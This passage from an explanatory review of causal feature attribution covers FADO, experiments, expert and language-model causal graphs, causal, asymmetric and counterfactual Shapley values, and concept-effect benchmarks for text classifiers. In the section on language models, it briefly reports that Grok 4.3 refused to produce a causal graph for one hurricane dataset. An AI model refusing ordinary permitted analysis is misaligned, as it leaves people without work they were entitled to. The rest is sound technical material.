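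FADO did worse on an e-mail marketing trial. A retailer had sent an e-mail about men's clothing to a random selection of its customers and recorded who later visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added several fake columns to the data, including a "leak", which was a noisy copy of the outcome, and ran FADO without specifying which column was the e-mail. The leak can't cause visits, so its true effect is zero, but FADO estimated it at 1.03, the largest effect in the table. The e-mail's effect in the trial was 0.22, and FADO estimated it at −0.01. SHAP also ranked the leak first, so using FADO instead would not have prevented the mistake.

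The same problem appeared in other tests. When Flaxman and colleagues combined real features with simulated outcomes, FADO estimated average effects between 0.35 and 1.12 for leaks. Plain correlation and regression did even worse on these leaks. In a laboratory device with adjustable lights, FADO estimated an effect of 0.92 for an infrared sensor, more than for any of the real causes, although the sensor only responds to the lights. FADO's estimate for this sensor did, however, have very high uncertainty.

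FADO also tends to underestimate real effects. In simulations where one feature directly caused the outcome, the average effect was 1.33 and FADO's average estimate was 0.66. The strongest light in the laboratory device had an effect of 1.70, which FADO estimated at 0.66. Its error margins are also too narrow. Ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so 82% of the time for linear models that the data can identify, and 39% for those that they can't. Flaxman and colleagues say that FADO ranks features reliably but should not be used to estimate effect sizes, though the sensor and leak cases suggest that its rankings need checking too.

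FADO's estimates of the treatment effect in 124 real randomised trials had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. CausalPFN, a similar network built to estimate the effect of a single treatment, reached 0.96. This is a fairly easy test of causal inference, because in a randomised trial the simple difference between the groups is already the right answer.

### Experiments

Randomisation works because a coin toss determines the feature's value, in place of everything that would normally influence it. The retailer didn't need to know why some customers visit more often than others, since those reasons were equally common, on average, in both groups. Randomisation also requires no assumption about the distribution of the noise.

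But an experiment usually measures the effect of only one feature. Even with over 42,000 customers, the e-mail trial didn't show how visits depend on how recently a customer last bought something or how much they had spent. Someone who wanted a causal score for every feature would have to run an experiment on each. For a bank, each experiment could take years, because the bank has to wait to see who repays.

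Many features also can't be randomised, either because it is impossible, as with age, or because it would be unethical, as with smoking, job loss or muscle weakness in children. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies children who have difficulty walking, and gives infeasible or unethical trials as a reason for using observational data.

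The statistician Paul Holland went further in 1986 with the slogan "No causation without manipulation". On a strict reading, it makes no sense to ask for the causal effect of someone's age or race. Researchers often get around this by changing something more specific. They can't assign an applicant's race, but they can send lenders matching applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This tests how lenders respond to the race they believe an applicant to be, which may be what a discrimination case needs, but it does not measure how race has affected the applicant's income or savings.

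Even the effect of income on saving may depend on why income changed. A promotion, longer hours and a gift could each raise someone's income by $10,000, and people might save a different share of each. The applicant from the previous section could not learn from an experiment with gifts how much of a pay rise he would save.

### Experts' graphs

Where experiments aren't possible, researchers often ask experts to draw the causal graph. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) collects four recent examples. For Alzheimer's disease, five experts each drew arrows between 11 variables, such as age, education and brain volume. For the effects of COVID-19 on the lungs, 7 to 12 experts took part in repeated sessions, and other experts then checked the result. A larger COVID-19 graph that covers complications in the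 rest of the body has 63 variables and 138 arrows. For bus delays in Sweden, the experts listed some arrows that must exist and some that can't, instead of drawing a whole graph.

Experts can use knowledge that isn't in the data, such as which event comes first or how a disease develops, but they don't always agree. The five experts' Alzheimer's graphs differed substantially, and the consensus graph kept every arrow that at least two of them had drawn. It could therefore include an arrow that the other three had left out. Leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

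Data can help researchers catch mistakes in a causal graph. If the graph implies that two variables are independent once a third is known, researchers can check whether they are. The cerebral palsy graphs that Batool and colleagues used had passed this kind of test. Failing the test means that something is wrong with the graph, but passing is weaker evidence that the graph is right, because every observationally equivalent graph would also pass.

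### Asking a language model

Large language models are trained on far more text than any panel of experts has read, and they answer causal questions in seconds. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) presents a well-known argument against relying on them. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to imply that a model trained only on observations can't learn about causes, yet language models often get causal questions right. The paper's explanation, which it calls a "loop hole", is that text is observational data that already contains the results of other people's experiments. For example, we could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, but we could also read it on Wikipedia. The paper concludes that language models recite causal facts without understanding them, and that the models of the time didn't even do this very well.

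The part about understanding now looks outdated. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested AI agents on invented stories with simulated data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The agents have to work out which causal questions the data can answer, answer those, and decline the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the stories and data were new, GPT-6 Astra could not have recited the answers from memory.

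But the stories told the agents what causes what, so these results show only that the best models can reason from a causal graph they are given. To know the right graph for a bank's applicants, a model still depends largely on what people have written. Reciting that text would be good enough if it were reliable, but some of it isn't. For example, people also write about the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes it wins, which Zečević and colleagues attribute to national wealth.

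Memorisation also makes language models look better than they are. Srivastava and colleagues found that a language model could reproduce every variable and arrow in two standard test graphs when given only the dataset's name. They also found that the same language-model method had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia, a standard graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on a newer graph about Alzheimer's. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the true arrows and avoiding false ones. The models in that study are old, but *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano could also recite Asia almost perfectly, though not the other four networks in its tests. Memorisation doesn't explain every good result. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, looked for signs that its model had memorised the graphs and found none.

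Batool and colleagues tested newer models on two graphs that experts had drawn for cerebral palsy. They also gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, access to more than 2,500 research papers, leaving out the two that contained the answers.

| Method | F1, energy used in walking | F1, walking movements |
|---|---|---|
| PC, using patient data | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with descriptions of the variables | 0.55 | 0.71 |
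| The same model with the best search method for that graph | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Both versions of the language model did far better than PC. Access to papers greatly improved the first graph but made the second slightly worse. At best, the model found 29 of the experts' 30 arrows but added 11 that the experts had not drawn. Some of these extra arrows may represent indirect effects, which a paper can describe correctly even when there should be no direct arrow.

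Several studies have found that language models and data work best together. Srivastava and colleagues kept the PC algorithm from deleting any link that the language model had proposed, which raised the score on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.54 to 0.67. On the graph with 63 variables, no method scored above 0.07. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) used guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 to guide a discovery algorithm that had only 100 samples, and the combination beat either one alone.

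These gains depend on variables with meaningful names. In *PRCD-MAP* (2026), a language model's suggestions improved the accuracy of causal discovery on air quality and medical data. A third dataset, about traffic, had anonymous variables, so a language model had no meaningful names to interpret. *PRCD-MAP* used statistical measures there instead, which barely helped. Many companies' datasets also have column names that would mean nothing to an outsider.

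A language model can also produce a convincing graph without using the evidence it is given. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) reports a test on posts from two hurricanes, using only posts that contained no relevant information. GPT-5.5 still produced partly correct graphs, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.41, so it must have relied on prior knowledge of hurricanes. Grok 4.3 refused to produce a graph for one of the two hurricanes. If a bank asked a language model to produce a graph from the bank's records, the result might describe how borrowers usually behave, and the bank might mistake it for a finding about its own customers.

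General knowledge is least useful when the cause is specific to one setting. In the subscription example, a language model could suggest that salespeople give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less, since this happens at many companies. Somebody would still have to ask the salespeople whether it happened at this company.

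## How can partial causal knowledge be built into importance scores?

A bank that can't draw a complete causal graph of its applicants' features still knows parts of it. For example, savings don't affect a person's age, and people usually finish school before they earn their current salary. Several methods add this kind of knowledge to Shapley values. Some restrict the orders in which features are added, while others change the value function, which fills in the features that haven't been added yet.

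### One model, one dataset, three graphs

In the earlier example, two features, x1 and x2, are always equal, and each is 1 in half of cases. If the model outputs x2 instead of x1, the output for the instance (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the features.

Interventional scores, which ignore the causal graph, give 0 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, because the model doesn't use x1. Two other methods take the graph into account:

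- *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It uses the conditional value function, so knowing one feature changes what we expect of the other.
- Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders but use the value function v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The intervention here takes place in the world, so when we set a feature, any features that it affects respond.

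Suppose x1 causes x2. If we set x1 to 1, x2 and the output also become 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the whole 0.5, and the causal scores average to 0.25 each. The asymmetric method allows only the order that starts with x1, so it gives 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2.

Now suppose x2 causes x1. Setting x1 no longer affects x2, so the output stays at 0.5 until we set x2. The causal scores become 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. A third possibility is that a hidden common cause makes the two features equal.

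| What is true in the world | Interventional (x1, x2) | Causal (x1, x2) | Asymmetric (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, so identifying the correct row requires other information. Even the correct graph doesn't fully determine the scores. In the first row, the causal and asymmetric methods use the same graph but differ in how much credit a cause shares with its mediator.

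In the last row, the asymmetric method gives credit to x1 although changing x1 would have no effect. Neither feature comes first in the causal order, so the method uses both orders, and the conditional value function treats x1 as evidence about x2. Heskes and colleagues consider this an error.

Janzing and colleagues argued that someone who only wants to know how the program works can ignore the graph. Heskes and colleagues chose to treat the features as things in the world. Their scores measure how the prediction would respond if something in an applicant's life changed, which is also what matters for recourse.

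### Season, temperature and bicycles

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model made similar predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C. The interventional scores for the two days were also similar and attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

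A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the other methods add. Suppose the model uses only temperature, and each degree adds 200 rentals to its prediction. The average temperature is 15°C over the year, 17°C in October and 7°C in December. At 13°C, it predicts 400 rentals below the yearly average on both days.

| Scores | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
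|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −400 | 0 | −400 |
| Causal | +200 | −600 | −800 | +400 |
| Asymmetric | +400 | −800 | −1,600 | +1,200 |

The asymmetric scores are the easiest to put into words. December normally lowers rentals by 1,600, and an unusually warm day adds back 1,200. The causal scores average that explanation with one in which temperature comes first and leaves nothing for the season to explain. On the real data, the asymmetric method also gave most of the weight to the season, while the causal scores divided it more evenly. Heskes and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, but they did not test either kind of explanation on people.

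The method requires fairly little causal knowledge. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, which here was the long-term trend, then the season, then four measures of the weather. For each group, the analyst must also say whether its features are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. The method can then split each score into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In the simplified example, the season's score is entirely indirect.

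Asymmetric scores need only the causal order, but they are more sensitive than causal scores to mistakes in it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets a score of 0.25. Now suppose an expert adds an arrow from the first coin to the second, and the data show that its strength is zero. Asymmetric scores must now add the first coin before the second. The first coin alone doesn't help predict the output, so its asymmetric score falls to 0 and the second coin's rises to 0.5. The causal scores stay at 0.25.

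### Giving credit to arrows

In the earlier loan example, an applicant's score was his income plus twice his savings, in thousands of dollars. He earned 40 and had saved 10, while the average applicant earned 60 and had saved 30, so he scored 60 points below average. Savings were half of income plus other influences, which cost him 10, perhaps through an illness. His 60 missing points therefore have three sources:

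- His low income cost him 20 points directly.
- His low income also reduced his savings by 10, which cost another 20 points.
- The other influences reduced his savings by 10 more, for the last 20 points.

With two features there are only two scores, so each method has to combine these somehow.

| Scores | Income | Savings | Where the 20 points that passed from income through savings go |
|---|---|---|---|
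| Interventional | −20 | −40 | To savings |
| Causal | −30 | −30 | Half to each |
| Asymmetric | −40 | −20 | To income |

Another approach, Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021), scores the arrows of the causal graph. In the first example, if x1 causes x2, the arrow from x1 to x2 gets 0.5, and so does the arrow from x2 to the output. Adding these scores would count the same credit twice, since it passes along both arrows. But if we draw any line that separates the starting features from the output, the scores of the arrows crossing it add up to the total.

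Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that in Shapley Flow only features with no incoming arrows contribute anything of their own. The loan applicant's scores would then not account for the illness. An analyst could probably solve this by adding the other influences to the graph as a separate starting point.

Their own method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on arrows instead of features. An intervention on an arrow fixes the value that one variable passes to another along that arrow only. For instance, we could calculate the applicant's savings from his real income of 40 while the bank's model still receives the average income of 60. The method has four steps:

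1. Start from average features.
2. Switch the arrows to the applicant's own values one at a time. The arrows into a feature must come before the arrows out of it.
3. Record how much the output changes at each step.
4. Average over all the allowed orders, and give each feature the total for the arrows that leave it.

Each of the applicant's three arrows gets −20, which matches the three sources above. The totals are −40 for income and −20 for savings, the same as the asymmetric scores.

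The two methods differ when features interact. Sun and colleagues point out that a cause always comes before its effects in the asymmetric method, so it never gets credit for interacting with them. DAG-SHAP partly fixes this. With the useless arrow between the two coins, DAG-SHAP would give them 1/6 and 1/3, which is less extreme than the asymmetric method's 0 and 1/2. But without that arrow each coin would get 1/4, so DAG-SHAP is also sensitive to arrows that have no effect.

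Sun and colleagues' main example is a model that outputs the larger of X1 and X2, where X2 equals X1 plus a random extra amount. For X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, they report scores of 1.5 for X1 and 0.5 for X2, and argue that X1 should score higher because it affects the output in two ways. However, their calculation starts from an output of zero, as if the extra amount were zero, and then uses its average value in later steps. If we treat the extra amount the same way throughout, either as zero or as its average, the two features get equal scores. Equal scores seem reasonable, since half of X2 came from X1.

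### Counterfactual Shapley values

The methods so far average over the circumstances of many cases. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, keep the circumstances of the case they are explaining. They start from David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and define the natural total effect of a set of features Z as

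the actual outcome − the average outcome if the features in Z had the values of a randomly chosen other case

Everything else about the case stays the same, including its unobserved influences, except for whatever Z affects. A counterfactual Shapley value uses this effect as the value function and averages over orders as usual.

For the loan applicant, this gives −30 for income and −30 for savings, the same as the causal scores, because his bank's formula adds the effects of the features together. The two sets of scores can differ when the effect of one feature depends on the others.

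Lee and colleagues propose three requirements for a good explanation:

- **Admissibility:** a feature gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what we observed.
- **Explanatory power:** a feature gets a nonzero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. Without this requirement, a method could pass by giving every feature zero.
- **Normality:** other things equal, a more unusual cause gets more credit. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as lightning, but oxygen is always there, so people usually mention the lightning.

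They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three, using a weak version of explanatory power that allows rare exceptions.

They also ran two experiments on images. The first used coloured digits, where the hue was a strong clue to the digit. Zeros were white, so changing their hue made no difference. One classifier learned from the coloured images and another from greyscale copies. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers, although only one used colour. Scores based on interventions correctly gave hue no credit for the greyscale classifier, but for the colour classifier they gave it credit even when the digit was a white zero.

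Counterfactual scores also gave hue a score of zero for the greyscale classifier. For the colour classifier on white zeros, the data only narrowed the score to a range that included zero. Lee and colleagues count this as a success, but it's a weak one, since the true score could be elsewhere in the range. It also isn't clear that the score should be zero, because half of the average comes from the order in which the method has already replaced the digit zero with another digit, and the hue of that new digit can matter.

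In the second experiment, two classifiers judged from photographs whether a person's mouth was open. One was trained on ordinary data, in which smiling people often had open mouths. Lee and colleagues reweighted the other's training data so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. They explained both classifiers' predictions for a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. Smiling tends to open the mouth, so it shouldn't explain why the second classifier judged his mouth to be closed. Both older kinds of score were clearly positive for smiling with both classifiers. The counterfactual score was positive for the first classifier and close to zero for the second.

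The classifiers showed a similar difference when a person was smiling with a closed mouth or had an open mouth without smiling. These tests used 20 photographs of each combination of smile and mouth. The results are more convincing than those for the digits, though in both experiments Lee and colleagues judged the scores against their own expectations of a good explanation.

Counterfactual scores are also the hardest to obtain, because even perfect experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use these scores to train software agents in simulated worlds, where they can rerun any situation with a different action. They still have to assume that the random influences on one situation are independent of those on another. Different assumptions could change the counterfactuals without changing how the simulator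 behaves.

### Why causal assumptions are unavoidable

Flaxman and colleagues cite a May 2026 revision of Lee and colleagues' report, *Improving causal explanations*, as proving an "Explanatory Impossibility Theorem". According to this theorem, no method, including SHAP and LIME, meets all the requirements for an explanation without making causal assumptions.

The example with x1 and x2 shows why something like this must be true. If x1 causes x2, changing x1 would change the output, so explanatory power requires a nonzero score for x1. If x2 causes x1, changing x1 would not change the output, so admissibility requires a score of zero. A method that uses only the model and the data has to return the same score in both cases, so it must break one of the requirements. The same argument applies when the two features aren't exactly equal, for example to a bank's model that uses only savings, where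 incomes and savings are normally distributed as in the previous section.

This applies only to features in the world, not to the numbers entered into a program.

Meeting a list of requirements is weaker evidence for a method than it sounds, because each group writes its own list. Lee and colleagues say that no earlier method meets their three requirements. Sun and colleagues list four and find that only DAG-SHAP meets them all. Heskes and colleagues' causal scores fail one of the four, called causality, because the calculation sets x2 to a value without letting x1 produce it. But an intervention normally does set a value directly, as when the benefactor in the first section topped up applicants' savings.

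### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

A wrong causal graph can give worse scores than no graph. Suppose an analyst believes that x1 causes x2, when in fact x2 causes x1. The causal method will give x1 a score of 0.25 and the asymmetric method will give it 0.5, but changing x1 would do nothing, and an interventional score would correctly be zero.

Where nobody knows the graph, we can try to learn it from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this and then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by a weight:

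γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|

Here Wᵢ is the total effect of feature i on the target in the learned graph, and the sum runs over all features. The method then rescales the scores so they still add up correctly.

A feature with no causal path to the target gets a weight of zero. In the lung cancer example, this would remove the credit for stained fingers, provided the learned graph was right. But if the model relied on stained fingers, perhaps because nobody had recorded smoking, a developer looking for faults would want to know that. Multiplying by a weight also can't raise a score of zero. If peer pressure has a Shapley value of zero because the model uses only smoking, its weighted score will be zero too, however strongly peer pressure affects smoking.

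The method in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos, 2026) learns the set of graphs that fit the data equally well, instead of choosing one, and returns a list of causal Shapley values. Assuming no hidden causes, the values for x1 and x2 would be 0.25 and 0.25 respectively if x1 causes x2, and 0 and 0.5 if x2 causes x1. A reader could see that x2 matters either way and that x1 might not.

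Roos also tested the scores when the learned set of graphs is wrong. In most settings, they were still closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than interventional or conditional scores were. This is encouraging for people who want causal Shapley values, but scores that are close on average can still be far off for particular features.

Even with the right graph, causal Shapley values can be a poor guide to how features affect the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues gave two methods the true graph and equations of simulated worlds, then compared each method's scores with the features' real effects. The table shows the correlations.

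| Simulated worlds | Causal Shapley | do-Shapley | Plain correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Nonlinear | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Neural network and hidden confounder | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Causal Shapley values did better than plain correlation only in the two kinds of world based on neural networks. They probably did no better in the other kinds because they explain the model's output, and a model can use features that don't cause the outcome. For example, a model that predicts lung cancer will use coughing, even though coughing doesn't cause lung cancer.

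The do-Shapley method replaces the model's output with the outcome itself, so its value function is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. Coughing then gets no credit, because setting it doesn't change whether anyone has cancer. In Flaxman and colleagues' test, a version that started with the true graph but learned the equations from data did almost as well, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Getting the graph right therefore seems to matter most.

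Two papers have made do-Shapley more usable. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) speeds up the calculation and applies it to two real datasets. *Exactly Computing Do-Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, 2026) shows that the data and assumptions need to identify only the effect of each feature on its own, not the effect of every combination of features.

### Can one number per feature describe causes?

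*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists mistakes from published papers, including reading a score as the change in the prediction if the feature increased by one unit. Adding a causal graph makes a similar mistake more tempting, which is to read the score as the effect of changing the feature to its average. If the loan applicant raised his income to the average, he would gain 40 points if his savings responded to the raise, and 20 if they didn't. His causal Shapley value for income is −30, the average of the two effects, so he might wrongly expect to gain 30 points.

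Splitting the score into direct and indirect parts helps only partly. His −30 for income consists of −20 direct and −10 indirect, but the true indirect effect is −20, and the other −10 is credited to savings. The asymmetric score of −40 matches what would happen if his savings responded, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on saving the extra money. The three arrow scores do show this, which is the best argument for methods like DAG-SHAP. Their disadvantage is the number of arrows, which can reach 78 in a model with 12 features, counting the arrows to the output.

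A score also depends on a comparison that it doesn't show. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent in a small simulated building takes 13 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. When it is compared with an agent that acts at random, nearly every step gets a similar amount of credit, because a mistake at any point could prevent success. When it is compared with an agent that always walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door, and the steps in the first room that the other agent would have got wrong. Both sets of scores are correct answers to different why-questions, but someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which question a set answers.

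## Is causal information easier to get when the question is about the model itself?

A bank can rerun its model as often as it likes, changing any input or intermediate value and seeing the result immediately, but it can't rerun a borrower's life with a higher salary. For tabular data, interventional scores use such experiments on the model to show what drives its output, without needing a causal graph.

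Causal questions about a model are harder to answer when its inputs are texts or images. An employer that uses a language model to screen CVs may want to know whether gender or experience affects the ratings, but neither is an input to the model. The input is several hundred words, and gender could show in a name, a pronoun or the mention of a women's football team. Researchers call properties like gender and experience concepts. People ask about concepts, but we can directly change only words, pixels and activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and output).

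### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model f as

E[f | do(C = c')] − E[f | do(C = c)]

The first term is the model's average output if we set the concept to c' in every input, and the second is the average if we set it to c. This is the usual formula for the average effect of a treatment, with the model's output in place of a patient's health.

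In Goyal and colleagues' simplest example, a network has to classify images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When the researchers recoloured the bars, its answers stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were strongly correlated.

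Bars are easy to recolour, but to measure how a doctor's gender affects an image classifier, we would have to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues train a second network to generate such pairs of images, but they warn that this network can pick up correlations of its own. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training images, the network may add a car when it should add only a bicycle.

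### Changing one concept in a CV

Take a CV from a 41-year-old woman who finished high school and has worked in digital marketing for nine years. There are at least two ways to change her gender:

- Replace "woman" with "man" and leave the rest alone. This is like sending lenders matching applications that differ only in the name.
- Write the CV she would have had if she had been a man all along. If men and women differ in how long they study, this CV might include a degree.

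The second change has a definite answer only if we know how gender affects people's lives. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get around this by inventing a world and writing down its equations. In their world, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and

education := 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + other influences, rounded

Each concept has a numerical code, with gender 0 for women and 1 for men. This candidate's codes for race and age add up to 1. If the other influences are zero, her education comes to 0.4, which rounds down to high school. As a man she would get 0.8, which rounds up to a bachelor's degree. The quality of a candidate follows a similar equation:

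quality := 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + other influences, rounded

Her nine years of experience count as 1. If she has no certificates or volunteering and the other influences are again zero, her quality is 0.3, which rounds to "not recommended". With the degree it would be 0.6, which rounds to "potential hire". Gender has no other path to quality in this world, so replacing only the word "woman" would leave her true quality unchanged.

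An employer worried about direct discrimination should probably make the first change. The second change brings back the problem from the earlier sections, because in a real case somebody has to supply the causal model.

Even the first kind of change is hard to make without changing something else. If we changed the candidate's age to 25 and kept her nine years of experience, she would have started her career at 16, and the model might react to that instead of to her age. Rewriting the whole text can also add unintended details. In one pair of CVs from Toker and colleagues, only the candidate's socioeconomic background was meant to change, from low to medium. But the new version also says that the candidate led teams and increased client engagement, which the original doesn't mention. If a screening model scored the new version higher, we could not tell which of these changes was responsible.

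### Testing explanations against known effects

Researchers need pairs of texts like these to check whether explanation methods work. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the forerunner of LIBERTy, by paying people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Running a model on both versions of a review shows the effect of the edit on that model.

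One model, a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings, raised its prediction by an average of 1.90 stars when the food went from bad to good, while human raters gave 1.84 stars more. For service, the model's increase was 1.42 stars and the raters' was 0.98, so the model gave service more weight than the raters did.

Abraham and colleagues then asked explanation methods to estimate such effects without seeing the edited review. Most could not beat a simple baseline, which finds another review with the desired combination of food, service and so on, and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline beat *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), among others. Because counterfactual texts are so hard to write, CausaLM leaves the text unchanged and trains a copy of the language model to "forget" a concept, such as which politician an article is about.

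Toker and colleagues' benchmark, published in January 2026, replaces the human editors with a known causal model:

1. Draw the concepts from the equations, for example a candidate's age, education and experience.
2. Draw a persona and a template based on real texts, so that the results vary.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text, with the randomness in its word choice turned off.
4. Change one concept, recalculate the concepts it affects, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona, template and other influences.

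Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models on three datasets: CVs, forum posts by people with symptoms of migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and interviews with nurses about their risk of violence at work. They fine-tuned three small models (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the data, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without extra training.

Many explanation methods give scores on an arbitrary scale, so the benchmark includes a measure called order-faithfulness, which is based only on the order of the effects. Suppose adding a degree raises a candidate's chance of a "recommended" rating by 0.20, and adding a certificate raises it by 0.05. An explanation that scores these changes 9 and 2 has them in the right order. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the order is right, over many pairs of changes and all the possible ratings, and guessing would get about half of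 them right. The error in the table below is the average distance from the true effects, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds a similar text that has the changed concept, using a network fine-tuned on the task to judge similarity | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | The same, but compares the predicted probabilities of all the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
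| Approx | Finds a text whose predicted concepts match exactly | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds a similar text using general-purpose sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds a similar text using a network without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CF Gen | Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | Erases the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

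Toker and colleagues also tested ConceptShap, which uses Shapley values to rank concepts by their overall importance. Its order-faithfulness was 0.33 to 0.45 on the three datasets, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for FT Match.

The low score for rewriting is surprising because rewriting had beaten matching in an earlier comparison on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that the earlier test rewarded language models for editing as people do, with as few changes as possible, rather than for working out what the text would have been. That is plausible, but their own test similarly favours matching, because the matched texts come from the same equations and GPT-4o prompts as the correct answers. A company with real CVs would not have that advantage. FT Match also does much better on DeBERTa-v3 (0.88) than on GPT-4o (0.70), which is closer to the kind of model people now want to explain.

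The benchmark can also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The numbers below are sums of the changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. The "true effect" is the effect on the outcome in the invented world.

| Data and concept | True effect | Qwen-2.5 (fine-tuned) | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
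| CVs: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o mostly responded less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned models did. Toker and colleagues think this is because developers train such models to avoid bias. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o responded to race in the violence data more than any other model. It also responded less than the fine-tuned models to general weakness, a symptom rather than a demographic concept. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned the invented patterns from the data and the other two had never seen them.

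GPT-4o's CV number for gender, 0.21, includes its response to degrees, because changing gender in this world also changes some candidates' education. An employer could not use this number to decide whether GPT-4o treats the words "man" and "woman" differently.

### Causal discovery without editing

Sometimes nobody can edit the concept at all. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose to label the concepts in a set of images, add a column for the model's prediction, and run causal discovery on the resulting table. They use FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. They can also rule out some arrows in advance, since a prediction can't affect what is in the picture. FCI can connect a concept to the prediction in three ways:

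- An ordinary arrow means that the concept is a cause of the prediction.
- A double-headed arrow means that the two share a hidden cause and the concept itself has no effect.
- An arrow that starts with a circle means that the data can't rule out either possibility.

Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. The outcome depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely. After training a network on the pixels, they deliberately left circles off the list of concepts. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause and gave rectangles a double-headed arrow. Both results were correct, and the double-headed arrow was also a clue that something was missing from the list.

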